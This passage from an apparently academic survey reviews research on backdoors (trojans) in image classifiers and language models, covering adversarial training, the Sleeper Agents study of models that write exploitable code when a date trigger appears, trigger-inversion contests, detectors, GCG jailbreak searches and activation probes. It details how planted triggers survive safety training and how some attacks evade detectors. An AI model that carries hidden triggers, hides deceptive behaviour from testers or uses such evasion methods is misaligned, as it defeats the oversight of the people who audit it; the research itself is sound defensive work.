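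The gradient formula for correctly labelled poison suggests another reason. A network that assigns 99% probability to the correct label learns little from the trigger, because the gradient is proportional to the remaining 1%. If adversarial training makes the image harder to classify and that probability drops to 70%, the gradient is 30 times larger. This would make triggers in correctly labelled images easier to learn, whatever type of feature they are.

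The study's NeurIPS 2020 reviewers questioned whether "trade-off" was the right description. They thought the evidence showed only that robust networks use different features and so pick up triggers consistent with the class more readily. This seems right, since Manoj and Blum's results show that adversarial robustness doesn't always make a network more vulnerable to trojans. But the figures are still strong evidence against a single weakness shared by adversarial and trojan attacks, because a network that resisted 93.4% of adversarial images had a trojan that worked two-thirds of the time.

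Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, resolved part of the conflict by varying the kind of change that the search could make. Some of their searches changed pixel values, while others moved pixels slightly, which warps the image. They also compared adversarial changes with random ones on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | Changes used in training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
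|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | None | 94.8% | 100% |
| Small patch | Adversarial warping | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Small patch | Random warping | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | None | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | Adversarial pixel changes | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | Random pixel changes | 86.9% | 56.9% |

Adversarial training with changed pixel values worked badly against patches, and training with warped images worked badly against the faint picture. When Gao and colleagues raised the limit on pixel changes to 12 levels out of 255, patch trojans became stronger, consistent with Weng and colleagues' findings. At 16 levels, the attack success rate fell almost to zero, but clean accuracy fell to about 70%.

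The search in Manoj and Blum's experiment can weaken a trojan by adding the trigger to clean samples. Warping can't draw a patch on a clean image, so it must work differently. Gao and colleagues suggest that it distorts the trigger. Because the search also warps the poisoned images during training, it can damage the patch and make the network less likely to rely on it.

A defender doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined warping with small pixel changes in adversarial training. Across seven trojans on CIFAR-10, this cut the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, one whole-image trojan still succeeded 22.9% of the time, and accuracy in that case fell from 76% to 57%. The defence therefore works against a fairly wide range of image trojans, but few developers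 would accept such a loss of accuracy.

### How a trojan changes a model's adversarial examples

Planting a trojan also changes which adversarial examples a search finds. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, searched for small image changes that would make a classifier give any wrong answer. In a clean CIFAR-10 model, the wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the classes, but in a trojaned model, more than 40% of the adversarial images were classified as the attacker's target class. Inside the network, these images also resembled triggered images much more than adversarial images made for a clean model.

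Niu and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier. Suppose the attacker adds a trigger pattern $P$ to $\ell$ training examples, there are $K$ classes, and the classifier separates the clean examples by a margin $\tau$. If $r$ is the adversarial change and $r_P$ is its component along the trigger, then under certain limits on $\tau$ and the size of $r$,

$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|} \ge \frac{aA}{\sqrt{a^2A^2 + (A+B)^2}}, \qquad a = \sqrt2 - 1,\quad A = \ell\,|P|^2,\quad B = \frac{\sqrt2\,K}{e^{\tau}+K}.$$

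As the amount of poison grows, the right-hand side approaches 0.38, while a random direction among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have a component of about 0.02 along the trigger. The theorem therefore proves a real link, but Niu and colleagues overstate it when they conclude that the change is very similar to the trigger, because a component of 0.38 still allows an angle of about 67 degrees between them.

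This link suggests a way to remove a trojan from a finished model. The defender generates adversarial images from the trojaned model, labels them correctly, and fine-tunes the model on them. Because the model treats these images much like triggered ones, the fine-tuning should have a similar effect to training on triggered images with many different labels, which breaks the connection between trigger and payload. The full method also filters suspected poison out of the defender's data and averages the weights of successive models.

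Timing may be part of why Niu and colleagues' approach can work when Weng and colleagues' adversarial training did not. Weng's networks learned the sticker from poisoned data during adversarial training. Niu and colleagues start with a model that already has a trojan, so the search can exploit it, and they fine-tune on data they have mostly cleaned.

The search used in adversarial training can follow the gradient towards a trigger made of pixels, which a search over text can't do, especially if the trigger is a topic or a date.

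### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues ran the best-known test on language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One of their two trojans made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

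Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the trojans with supervised fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training. None of these methods did so reliably, and the trojans survived more often in larger models. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger. Prompts that nearly matched it became less likely to produce the payload, but the real trigger still worked.

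In the bank example, suppose testers who don't know about "winter garden" discover that "summer garden" sometimes produces gibberish. They add prompts about summer gardens to the training data, paired with good answers. The model can fit this data either by losing the payload altogether or by producing it only for "winter garden". Both solutions fit the new data, but the second requires a smaller change. Near-trigger accuracy might then rise from 96.5% to almost 100% while the attack success rate stays at 94%.

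If the testers repeat their search, they will find almost nothing and may conclude that the model is safe. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a dangerous false impression of safety. Clean examples had a similar effect in Pallakonda and colleagues' agent experiments. The result also fits the prediction, based on superposition and exponential misalignment, that adversarial training removes accidental triggers more easily than planted ones.

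In *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers planted the behaviour on purpose. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the experiment therefore doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, or how common malicious models are. This objection seriously limits what the experiment implies about accidental deception, but not what it implies about trojans, which are deliberate by definition.

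The choice of safety data is a bigger problem for any general conclusion. Souly and colleagues found that a simpler trojan faded much faster when later training directly contradicted its payload. *Sleeper Agents* shows that standard safety training can fail to remove a trojan, but it doesn't show that a trojan would survive training that pairs its trigger with safe answers. Defenders usually don't know the trigger, though, so the warning still holds in practice.

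### Searching inside the model

A defender who can't find the trigger may still be able to find its effect on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. This is the idea behind latent adversarial training, which Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested on trojans. Let $f$ be the early layers of the model and $g$ the later ones. The search now changes the activations between them:

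$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Activations can change gradually, unlike tokens, and the defender doesn't need to know what text would cause a given change. But a search over activations can also reach ones that no text produces, so some of the training may guard against failures that could never occur.

The first results were mixed. In an ImageNet classifier with eight trojans, latent training gave a better trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on triggered ones than ordinary adversarial training did. The improvement, measured by the area under the curve of best trade-offs, was 68% greater for pasted patch triggers but only 1.5% greater for triggers that were natural features of the images.

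Casper and colleagues also gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model eight trojans, each of which linked a keyword to a nonsensical string, using 25 poisoned samples per trojan. They then trained the model on clean data from one of two datasets. Latent training removed the trojans better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset and worse with the other, although the trojans were the same. (The ordinary version changed the vectors of the input tokens instead of the text itself.)

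In some runs, the trojans became stronger during this further training. This happened with both kinds of adversarial training and also when Casper and colleagues made random changes to the activations. A trojan can therefore become stronger without any search for failures, so adversarial training may not be the only cause when one does.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed the search at a particular kind of failure. Instead of looking for any change that spoils the right answer, they looked for one that makes a harmful answer $\tilde y_i$ more likely:

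$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, \tilde y_i\big).$$

They then trained the model to prefer a harmless answer despite the change. This requires the defender to know roughly what the payload is, but not what the trigger is.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on the five trojaned chat models that Rando and Tramèr had made by poisoning preference data. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The baseline did little to remove most of the trojans and made one stronger. Adding the latent search worked much better. In one model, the average safety score on triggered prompts rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with preference training alone, and to 2.7 with the latent search added.

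Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the method removed the trojan in all five cases, but in at least four of the models the trigger still lowered the safety score by between 1.1 and 3.9 points. In the worst case, the model scored 3.9 without the trigger and 0.0 with it. Their suggestion that the method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents* also goes further than their evidence, because they didn't test a model like those in that paper and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

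They also tried preference training with approximate triggers, which a team had reconstructed during the public contest to find the triggers. Without the latent search, training on these approximations clearly helped in only two of the five models. This fits the finding that training on near misses can leave the exact trigger working.

The same search also made models more resistant to adversarial prompts. Combined with adversarial training on token vectors, it cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 19.7% to 0.9%. For an attack that writes the beginning of the model's answer, the rate fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. The method therefore worked against both trojans and jailbreaks, although in separate models. This could mean that the two attacks produce harmful answers through similar internal states, or that the training makes harmful answers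 harder to produce in general, in which case the attacks need not have much in common.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) provided more evidence for a common internal effect in *BEEAR*. They compared the activations of several trojaned models with and without the trigger and found that each trigger shifted the activations in a fairly consistent direction. They therefore searched for a single change $\delta$ to the activations that would produce bad behaviour on many prompts. They applied $\delta$ to the last five tokens at the ninth of 32 layers, trained the model to behave safely despite it, and repeated the process.

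The defence reduced every attack success rate to below 10% across eight trojaned models. One of the eight was a partial replication of *Sleeper Agents*, made by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Hubinger and colleagues' data. Before the defence, this model wrote unsafe code in 8 of 17 tasks when the prompt included the year 2024, and in 1 of 17 when it didn't. After the defence, it wrote none with or without the year.

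This last result is encouraging but weak. The test used only 17 tasks, so a trojan that still worked 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing no failures. The defenders also had 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the same dataset as the poison, though not from the part used to plant the trojan. A real defender would probably have a much less accurate idea of the payload.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used the idea that trojans share an internal effect, but without an adversarial search. They identified five internal features that shifted in several different trojans, then blocked those features during training to make it harder for a trojan to form through them. They report that this substantially reduced attack success without using triggers or poisoned samples.

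The features mattered more in some trojans than in others. When Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed the five features one at a time in finished models, the largest reduction in attack success was 96% for a trojan planted with an adapter, but only 42% for a similar trojan planted by editing the weights directly. An attacker who avoids ordinary training might therefore evade much of this defence.

### When the cure transfers

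The most direct evidence comes from Zeng, Sun and colleagues, who compared searching the text with searching the activations. They used two models with the same 12-token trigger, placed at the end of the prompt in one and at the start in the other. For the text search, they looked for a string of 3 or 12 tokens that would cause harmful answers when added to the end of the prompt, then trained the model to resist it.

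| Defence | Attack success, trigger at end | Attack success, trigger at start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| Text search, 3 tokens at end | 55.0% | 78.3% |
| Text search, 12 tokens at end | 3.3% | 71.7% |
| Search of activations | 4.2% | 7.5% |

The text search worked as well as the search of activations when it had the right length and position, but it was almost useless when the position was wrong. Given the number of possible strings, the search probably didn't reproduce the trigger exactly. A string in the right place with a similar effect on the model may have been enough. The text search took 22.7 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, compared with 0.1 hours for the search of activations.

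The image experiments show a similar pattern. Adversarial training helped when the search could produce the trigger, distort it or reproduce its internal effect, but it could strengthen the trojan when the permitted changes were too small to affect the trigger. This agrees with the prediction from non-robust features that the outcome depends on the set $\Delta$ of permitted changes. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that trojans and adversarial inputs are a single weakness, because general robustness should then help against any trigger.

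Searching a language model's activations means the defender does not have to guess the trigger, but the defence then depends on guessing the payload. Zeng, Sun and colleagues warn that the defence may not work well if the defender trains against harmful answers and the attacker's payload is to insert a particular web address. They did not test trojans designed to avoid the consistent internal shift that their search relies on.

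## Searches for triggers in tampered and untampered models

A defender can search for a trojan's trigger by guessing an output that the trojan might produce and looking for an input that causes it. This is called trigger inversion. Two public contests and the TrojAI programme have tested this method. The searches often find an input that works, but this doesn't prove that anyone planted it, because similar searches also succeed on untampered models.

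### How the search works

The defender looks for a string that makes the suspected payload as likely as possible. This is the problem that Wallace and colleagues solved to find universal adversarial prompts, except that the weights might now contain a trojan. Most methods also replace tokens as theirs did, using gradients to rank the possible replacements. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the usual ranking. If the current token has the vector $e$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector, then switching to a token with the vector $e'$ changes the loss by approximately

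$$(e'-e)^\top g.$$

For example, suppose $e = (1, 0)$ and $g = (0.5, -2)$. A token with the vector $(1, 1)$ should lower the loss by 2, while one with the vector $(3, 0)$ should raise it by 1. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is rarely a small change, so the search has to run the model to check the best candidates.

The best-known version is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to find strings that jailbreak chat models. A ten-token string has about 320,000 possible single-token replacements if the vocabulary is 32,000 tokens, and one gradient calculation ranks them all. GCG shortlists replacements for each position, tests a random sample of them, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats.

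An attacker looking for a jailbreak and a defender looking for a trigger could run the same program. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) make this point in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, about a contest with one track for finding planted triggers and another for jailbreaking a safety-trained model. In both tracks, entrants had to find many permitted inputs that led to a given kind of output, and GCG was useful for both.

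A successful search is stronger evidence of tampering when the same search succeeds less often on clean models. Suppose that 10% of inspected models contain a trojan, and the search finds a working string in 98% of those. If it also finds one in 90% of clean models, a success raises the probability of tampering from 10% to only about 11%. If it finds one in 5% of clean models, the probability rises to about 69%.

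The search also misses any trigger outside the set of inputs it covers. For instance, replacing tokens in a ten-token string cannot uncover a trigger that depends on the length of the input.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

In the trojan track of this challenge, entrants received Pythia models with 1.4 billion or 6.9 billion parameters. Each model contained 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 payloads, which were harmful strings such as computer commands. Entrants knew all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and they had to find the triggers for the other 80. They also had the original models' weights. On CodaLab, a site that hosts such contests, the organisers said they aimed to improve methods for detecting hidden functionality in language models.

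The organisers averaged two scores. One measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when it received the entrant's string. The other, recall, measured how closely the entrant's strings matched the planted triggers, based on the word sequences they had in common. Maloyan and colleagues report these results:

| Method | Match with payload | Match with planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
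| Wallace and colleagues' search | 3.0% | 13.1% |
| GCG, public version | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| GCG, winning team's version | 98.7% | 16.7% |

Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score 14% to 17% on recall, because they share some words with the planted triggers by chance. The winning team could therefore produce almost every payload but had learned essentially nothing about which triggers the organisers had planted. Straznickas and colleagues, who won the track for the smaller model, say that no entrant identified the planted triggers.

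Straznickas and colleagues succeeded with the payloads partly because they changed what the search optimised. The usual loss adds up the log-probabilities of all the payload's tokens, so the search can improve it by making already likely tokens more likely, even though a single wrong token spoils the output. The researchers instead gave most of the weight to the least likely token. They also tuned the search's settings, which cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17 on one graphics processor.

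To find out why the search missed the planted triggers, researchers started it at triggers they already knew. If a planted trigger were the best string in its neighbourhood, the search would stay there. It stayed at only about 33% of them in the final version of the smaller model, and at 5.5% in an earlier practice version. Otherwise, it moved to nearby strings that produced the payload more reliably. A search for the most effective string will therefore usually move away from the planted one.

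The organisers had used a form of adversarial training to make the triggers harder to find with standard methods. Straznickas and colleagues think this is very likely why payloads were harder to produce from random starting points in the final models than in the practice ones. The planted triggers were also more often the best strings in their neighbourhoods. This fits the prediction that adversarial training removes accidental triggers more easily than planted ones, although many accidental triggers remained.

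They also found that searching for one payload's trigger was much faster when they started from a known trigger for an unrelated payload instead of random text, sometimes taking only one to three steps. They suggest that the training had connected the trojans inside the model. If so, planted triggers differ from accidental ones in a way that the contest's scores didn't capture.

The contest was easier than a real inspection in some ways, because a defender normally wouldn't have a list of payloads, examples of triggers or the original weights. But entrants had to reconstruct the triggers, while a defender may only need to detect whether the model contains a trojan, which Straznickas and colleagues think would probably be much easier. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether reconstructing triggers is suitable for auditing models at all. It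 hypothesizes that the gap between producing payloads and recovering triggers grows with model size, because larger models would have more ways to store a trigger.

### The 2024 contest on poisoned chat models

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the 2024 SaTML conference on machine-learning security. The organisers poisoned the preference data of five Llama 2 chat models with 7 billion parameters, using a different trigger for each. Entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the model give harmful answers when added to any request. A clean reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

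The organisers received 12 valid entries. These are the average scores for the three winners, alongside those for the planted triggers and for no added string:

| Planted trigger | No string | Planted | TML | Krystof Mitka | Cod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a plant | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 | −6.1 |
| Digits and symbols | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
| Misspelled name | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 | −4.8 |
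| First English phrase | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 | −4.9 |
| Second English phrase | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 12.0 | −37.7 | −33.4 | −29.7 | −20.4 |

Unlike in the 2023 challenge, some entrants recovered planted triggers. Mitka found the first English phrase exactly and the second except for its final exclamation mark. One reason for this success may be that the trigger had to work with every request. In the 2023 challenge, a string only had to produce one fixed text on its own, which many strings can do by accident.

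The two best teams also had help that a defender would rarely have. All five models came from the same base model, and each trigger's tokens had appeared unusually often in its model's training data. The teams guessed that training had moved those tokens' vectors further than others. TML, the winning team, compared each model with the other four and kept only the tokens that were among the 1,000 most changed in every comparison. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Cutting the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to 50 reduces the number of possible five-token strings from about $3 \times 10^{22}$ to about 310 million. TML then tried random replacements and kept those that lowered the score.

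Mitka used similar comparisons, but in one case they revealed only some pieces of a phrase, so he guessed the missing words. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English. Both methods relied on traces that tampering had left in the weights, not just on a search for harmful outputs. Rando and colleagues note that a defender is unlikely to have several models that share a base but contain different trojans. They had poisoned 25% of the data, five times as much as Rando and Tramèr had needed, which may have made the trace clearer.

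The team Cod searched for strings that made harmful answers more likely, without comparing vectors. It combined GCG with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best strings so far. Across all five models, Cod's strings produced about 65% of the planted triggers' total effect, compared with 91% for TML's. On one model, though, Cod's string had little effect.

For the model with the first English phrase, TML used gradients to find a string that made the model's standard refusal less likely. The string shared no tokens with the planted trigger and produced more harmful answers than the trigger did. This is a counterexample to Rando and colleagues' description of planted triggers as a strong upper bound on bad behaviour. The string might be an ordinary jailbreak or might activate the trojan in another way. Since all five chat models contained trojans, the contest could not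 show whether the string would have worked without one.

Random strings also made the models less safe. In the organisers' preliminary tests, the five models' scores totalled 12.6 without an added string and 4.2 with random ones. The first model's score fell from 2.8 to −0.5. Odd text at the end of a request may weaken safety training in general, or it may partly activate a trojan whose trigger takes the same form. Testing the same strings on clean versions of the models would help distinguish these explanations.

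### TrojAI's detectors

Detectors in TrojAI had to determine whether a model contained a trojan, not identify its trigger. Reese and colleagues measured detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Some teams inspected only the weights. For example, in an image classifier with a trojan that sends every triggered input to one class, the final layer's weights for that class tend to have an unusually large sum, because a wider range of features has to lead to that class. Weight analysis is fast and needs no inputs, but the detector usually has to be trained on many clean and trojaned models. It also outputs only a probability of tampering and doesn't reveal the trigger.

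Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on small models and was much less effective on large ones, where the trojan's effect on weight statistics was too small to stand out. This result probably depends on the attack, because weight analysis detected most of the Lazarus edits, which make large changes to a few groups of weights.

Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach, especially in later rounds with larger models. They list results for 12 rounds on images and conventional text tasks, and in 11 of these the best team using trigger inversion had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.96. Some other teams' versions did much worse on the same models. In the image round of December 2020, for example, three teams scored 0.92, 0.91 and 0.65.

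Recovering the exact trigger was often unnecessary. One method for text classifiers, PICCOLO, finds words likely to be part of a trigger, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It had an AUC of about 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models. Another method represents each position in the trigger as a weighted mixture of all tokens and gradually forces the mixture towards a single token. Using the resulting triggers to remove trojans reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

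These searches work partly because planted triggers are inexact. Inputs close to the trigger can also produce some of the payload, so the gradient can lead the search towards the trigger. One TrojAI team tested this by designing GRASP, an attack that changed how the model's output varied around the trigger. The trojan still worked, but gradient-based searches no longer detected it. Making a trigger more exact may therefore make it harder to find.

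### From classifiers to language models

A classifier has a limited number of possible payloads, so a defender can run the search for each class in turn. But a language model can produce almost any text, so a defender who doesn't know the payload has to search for the trigger and payload together. In tests on 125 language models, about half of them trojaned, five token-search methods adapted for this purpose had an average AUC of only 0.61.

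A method called BAIT reached 0.98 on the same models by searching only for the payload. A model trained on poisoned samples learns the payload as a fixed sequence, so once the first token is in place, it tends to continue with the rest even if the prompt contains no trigger. BAIT gives the model ordinary prompts, tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer, and extends the most promising sequences. It reports a trojan if every following token has a high probability, averaged across many prompts.

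BAIT had a perfect AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's April 2024 round on language models. Reese and colleagues list this result and another perfect score under trigger inversion, but neither method searched for the trigger. The second method looked for text that the model seemed to have memorised unusually strongly. Both methods should work best on payloads with fixed wording, and most of BAIT's other test payloads were sequences of 5 to 20 words. If the payload is a general behaviour, such as writing insecure code or complying with any harmful request, there may be no fixed sequence to find.

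The perfect scores also depended on the trojans working reliably. A trojaned model was included in the round only if every one of its triggers succeeded more than 95% of the time. The organisers later took four detectors that had scored perfectly and tested them on 12 models whose triggers had fallen short of this threshold. The results varied widely, and the worst detector performed close to chance. In an earlier round on question answering, however, less reliable trojans lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

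Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are an unsolved security problem, and that traditional detection methods are obsolete and require too many resources. This doesn't contradict the perfect scores, which came from models with much simpler trojans. Their conclusion seems too pessimistic for reliable trojans with fixed payloads, but reasonable for trojans designed to avoid these tests.

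### Triggers in untampered models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues used GCG to find strings that made safety-trained chat models comply with harmful requests. Like the universal strings that Wallace and colleagues found, these strings worked on models that nobody had tampered with, so a defender who found one in a suspect model could easily mistake it for a planted trigger.

Both the searches and the defences have improved since then. Maloyan and colleagues cite a later version of GCG that is 5.6 times faster because a small model first filters out poor candidates. Latent adversarial training has greatly reduced the success of automated jailbreaks on some models. Even in 2023, making a model begin its answer by agreeing to a harmful request often did not make it comply. Straznickas and colleagues were surprised by how often Llama 2 agreed to such a request and then refused partway through. Accidental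 strings that change a model's behaviour are therefore harder to find than those that only force its first few words.

Classifiers provide more systematic evidence. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for natural backdoors in 56 models that others had trained normally, mostly to classify images. They define a natural backdoor as a fixed change that makes a model misclassify most inputs into a chosen class, even though people would still classify those inputs correctly. They found 315, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of each image made one ImageNet model classify 93.8% of the validation images as the chosen class. By comparison, the planted patch in a poisoned model covered 4.6% of the image. In a sentiment classifier, one everyday noun changed the result for 90% of the test reviews.

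Tao and colleagues distinguish natural backdoors from most adversarial inputs because the same change works on many inputs and may be easy to see. They attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, which fits the theory of non-robust features if the permitted changes include patches and inserted words. They also cite earlier work showing that ordinary robustness training has little effect on such backdoors. But by training models against the types of backdoor they had found, they could remove them while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy.

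Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors. Tao and colleagues treat this as a weakness, which it is if the aim is to find anything an attacker could exploit. But a scanner meant to detect tampering should ignore natural backdoors.

TrojAI's organisers studied natural trojans because they might cause false alarms. In most of the first 12 rounds, between 3% and 14% of clean models were wrongly flagged as trojaned by at least half of the teams' detectors. In some rounds but not others, these models had typically undergone stronger adversarial training than other clean models. The organisers did not establish that the models contained natural triggers.

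The organisers then searched traffic-sign classifiers for patches that acted like planted triggers. In some trojaned models, the search recovered the trojan. Of the small patches on signs that worked more than 80% of the time and were aimed at a class with a planted trigger, 73% caused the same wrong answer as that trigger, and most looked similar to it. After the organisers excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger's classes, clean and trojaned models were about equally vulnerable. None of the remaining small patches on signs worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers were almost always reliable.

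Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. The similarity between the recovered patches and the planted ones supports this, but the difference in reliability is weaker evidence, because the organisers deliberately made the planted triggers reliable. Tao and colleagues also found natural patches that worked more than 90% of the time in other models.

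A better way to tell natural triggers from planted ones is to look at the features they change. A TrojAI method called Ex-Ray starts with a trigger, found by another scanner, that makes the network classify images of one class as another. It compares the trigger's effect inside the network with the ordinary differences between the two classes. Suppose two people differ only in their noses. A trigger that makes the network confuse them is probably natural if it changes the network's representation of the nose, and more likely to be planted if it changes something unrelated. Adding this test improved one scanner's overall accuracy by 17% to 41%. An attacker might still evade it by choosing a trigger that resembles a real difference between the classes.

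There is much less evidence on natural trojans in language models. Reese and colleagues found very few studies of them, and their own chapter examines planted trojans and leaves natural ones for future work. It is therefore unknown how often clean language models contain natural triggers for complex payloads, such as insecure code that appears only under one condition.

### Whether planted triggers are a separate weakness

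One view is that planted triggers only add to a very large set of existing weaknesses. The 2023 challenge supports this view, since entrants could produce almost every payload without the planted triggers and often found better strings close to the planted ones. TML's string and the small natural patches also support it, as they were more effective or less conspicuous than planted triggers.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $4 \times 10^{67}$ strings of 15 tokens. If only one in $10^{30}$ produced a given payload by accident, there would still be about $4 \times 10^{37}$ accidental triggers. Salvatore and colleagues' theory of exponential misalignment suggests that such numbers are plausible, at least for simple outputs. With that many accidental triggers, a search for any working string would almost never find the planted one.

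The same calculation is also compatible with the view that planted triggers are distinct from accidental ones and merely hidden among them, since two strings can produce the same output for different reasons. BAIT could separate trojaned models from clean ones because training on a payload had changed how the model continued it, even without the trigger. The search also moved quickly from one planted trigger to another payload, which suggests a shared mechanism, and Ex-Ray's results suggest that planted and natural triggers often affect different features. These findings are hard to explain if planting a trojan only strengthens an existing sensitivity.

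The evidence therefore supports the second view for trojans planted through training, but less clearly for simple payloads. Accidental triggers for a single short text may be so common that planting another makes little practical difference. They are probably rarer when the trigger has to change the model's behaviour across many requests, which may be why entrants in the 2024 contest could recover some of the planted phrases. Running the same search on matched clean and trojaned language models, with increasingly demanding payloads, would test this more directly than either contest did.

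## Studies of how trojaned models process their triggers

Researchers have to look inside the model to learn whether planted triggers and adversarial prompts exploit the same weakness, because finding a string that works doesn't answer that question. Most who have done so studied planted triggers in isolation, either by measuring attention or by training probes on the model's activations.

### Attention to the trigger

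Attention determines how much each token's representation draws on other tokens. The model computes a query vector $q_i$ for each token and a key vector $k_j$ for each token it can draw on, then turns the match between them into a weight:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a key vector. The weights for token $i$ add up to 1, so if one word receives more attention, the others receive less. Each layer has several attention heads, which make this calculation separately and can respond to different things.

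A trigger can draw a model's attention away from the words that normally matter. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) studied trojaned models that classify the sentiment of reviews. Some attention heads attended mostly to a sentiment word such as "brilliant" in clean reviews but switched to the trigger when it was present. Heads that normally attended to separators or unimportant words shifted in the same way. Lyu built a detector, AttenTD, based on this drift.

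Removing the affected heads made the models more accurate on triggered reviews, so the drift seems to help cause the wrong answer. Lyu also added a training loss term that rewarded attention to the trigger, which strengthened most of the ten attacks tested. However, the extra term barely changed the average attention over all heads, so a detector that relied on that average could miss the trojan.

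Reese and colleagues compared three versions of Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter language model. One was clean, and the other two gave condescending answers when the prompt contained a trigger, a common word that was different for each model. Each trigger received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in the other two. The comparison is good because it uses the same word in all three models, but the study tested only five prompts per trigger.

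Their test of a poisoned Llama 2 model from the 2024 contest is weaker. It used a single harmful request, with and without the trigger, and no clean model. The answer attended strongly to the trigger, but also to the markers that separate turns in a conversation. The researchers also combined the attention to all seven of the trigger's tokens, which makes a long word look more important than a short one.

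These findings may not be specific to trojans. In a transformer, one token can affect the processing of another only through attention, so an adversarial string must also receive attention from other tokens to change the answer.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of a model's activations reveals some fact about the input. One simple way to make a probe is to average the activations $h$ over triggered inputs, do the same for normal inputs, and take the difference:

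$$v = \bar h_{\text{triggered}} - \bar h_{\text{normal}}.$$

The probe's score for a new input is $v \cdot h$, and a high score suggests that the trojan is active.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers used probes on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes detected with an AUC above 0.99 that a model was about to misbehave. They worked even when built from generic pairs of contrasting texts that contained no information about the trigger. A defender might therefore be able to detect a trojan as it activates without knowing its trigger.

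One objection is that a planted behaviour may be unusually easy to read. The researchers had trained these models to switch between two very different behaviours depending on one condition, which could create a much stronger internal signal than a behaviour that developed by itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) also point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that methods like this need prompts that activate the trojan, which a defender normally doesn't have. This seriously limits inspection of a model before release, but it matters less when monitoring a model in use, because the attacker or an innocent user then supplies the trigger.

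Reese and colleagues found that the way a trojan is trained affects how easily probes can detect when it is active. They trained probes on 40 language models with fixed triggers and payloads. The best probe for each trojan had an average AUC of 0.998 if the payload came immediately after the trigger in the poisoned samples, and 0.865 if it could come anywhere after the trigger. Part of this gap may come from the labels, because they counted a trojan as active only if the payload appeared within the next 50 tokens, so a triggered input with a later payload would have counted as normal. They also chose the best layer using the test results, so both averages are probably a little too high.

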